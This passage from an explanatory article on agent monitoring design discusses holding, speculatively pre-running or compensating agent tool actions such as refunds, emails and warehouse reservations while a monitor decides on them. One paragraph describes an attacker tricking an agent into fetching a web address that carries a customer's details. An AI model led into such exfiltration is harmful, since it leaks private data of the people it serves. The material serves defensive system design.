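The shop could follow the same rule by saving a held refund to disk before telling the agent that the request is pending. After a restart, the software could then find the refund and continue waiting for the verdict.

### Running ahead for speed

Some systems hold effects mainly to make agents faster. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts working while the user is still speaking. It runs read-only tools as soon as it has enough information to do so, but holds tools that change something until the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan.

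Suppose a customer says, "I'd like a refund for my coffee machine. Actually, could you send me a new one?" After the first sentence, the agent can look up the order and prepare a refund. After the second, it can replace the refund with an order for a new machine before any money has moved. The method made agents 1.3 to 1.7 times faster with large cloud models, with a small loss of accuracy, and 1.6 to 2.2 times faster with small models trained for it.

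Holding a tool until the instruction is complete doesn't show that the action is safe, so the builder still needs a monitor at the point of release. Letting the agent read early can be risky too. If an attacker tricks the agent into fetching a web address that contains a customer's details, the request leaks those details even though it changes nothing. *Kairos* therefore checks such requests before they are sent.

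*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and runs some state-changing actions before the agent requests them. It predicts a slow action and runs it in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. If the agent later requests exactly that action and the real environment is still at the version the copy started from, the system uses the result. Otherwise it discards the copy and runs the requested action normally.

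In replays of recorded runs, predicting tool calls and running them early in a sandbox reduced average completion times by 11.8% to 32.5%. The savings were largest when the agent's model generated text fastest. Only 17% of tool calls lasted a second or more, but they accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools, so the system gains most by predicting the slow ones. It runs an action early only if the sandbox can contain its effects, so it could compile a program in advance but couldn't send a refund.

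### Undoing instead of holding

The builder can also let an action take effect and reverse it if the monitor rejects it or a later step fails. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) includes this option in its definition of a transaction, which requires a failed task's intermediate effects to be rolled back or compensated for. Rolling back restores the earlier state. Compensation is a new action that makes up for the first, such as cancelling a reservation.

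*POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that do this. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the task, and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them. *POLAR* criticises both because nobody can audit the recovery until it has happened. The shop could at least review its standard compensating actions in advance, and should send them through the monitor like any other action.

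The travel booking in *Atomix* shows why different steps need different methods. The agent can get a refund on a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. A system that relies on compensation alone would send the email before learning that the booking had failed. If the system holds only the email, the agent can still make the reservations and use their confirmation numbers.

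For the shop, the choice depends on whether it can undo the action and whether the agent needs the result:

| | The agent can continue without the result | The agent needs the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The shop can undo the action cheaply** | Hold it, or let it through and undo it if necessary | Let it through and undo it if necessary |
| **The shop can't undo the action** | Hold it | Make the agent wait for the verdict |

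The shop can usually hold an email to the customer until the verdict arrives. If the agent needs the payment processor's refund number for its next step, it has to wait for the verdict. The agent can reserve a replacement machine in the warehouse before the verdict, because it needs the reservation number and the shop can cancel the reservation.

But the shop can cancel only until the warehouse ships the machine. If staff pack orders within 10 minutes, a verdict after 15 minutes may come too late. The shop could have the warehouse wait for the monitor's approval before shipping. The agent would still get its reservation number immediately.
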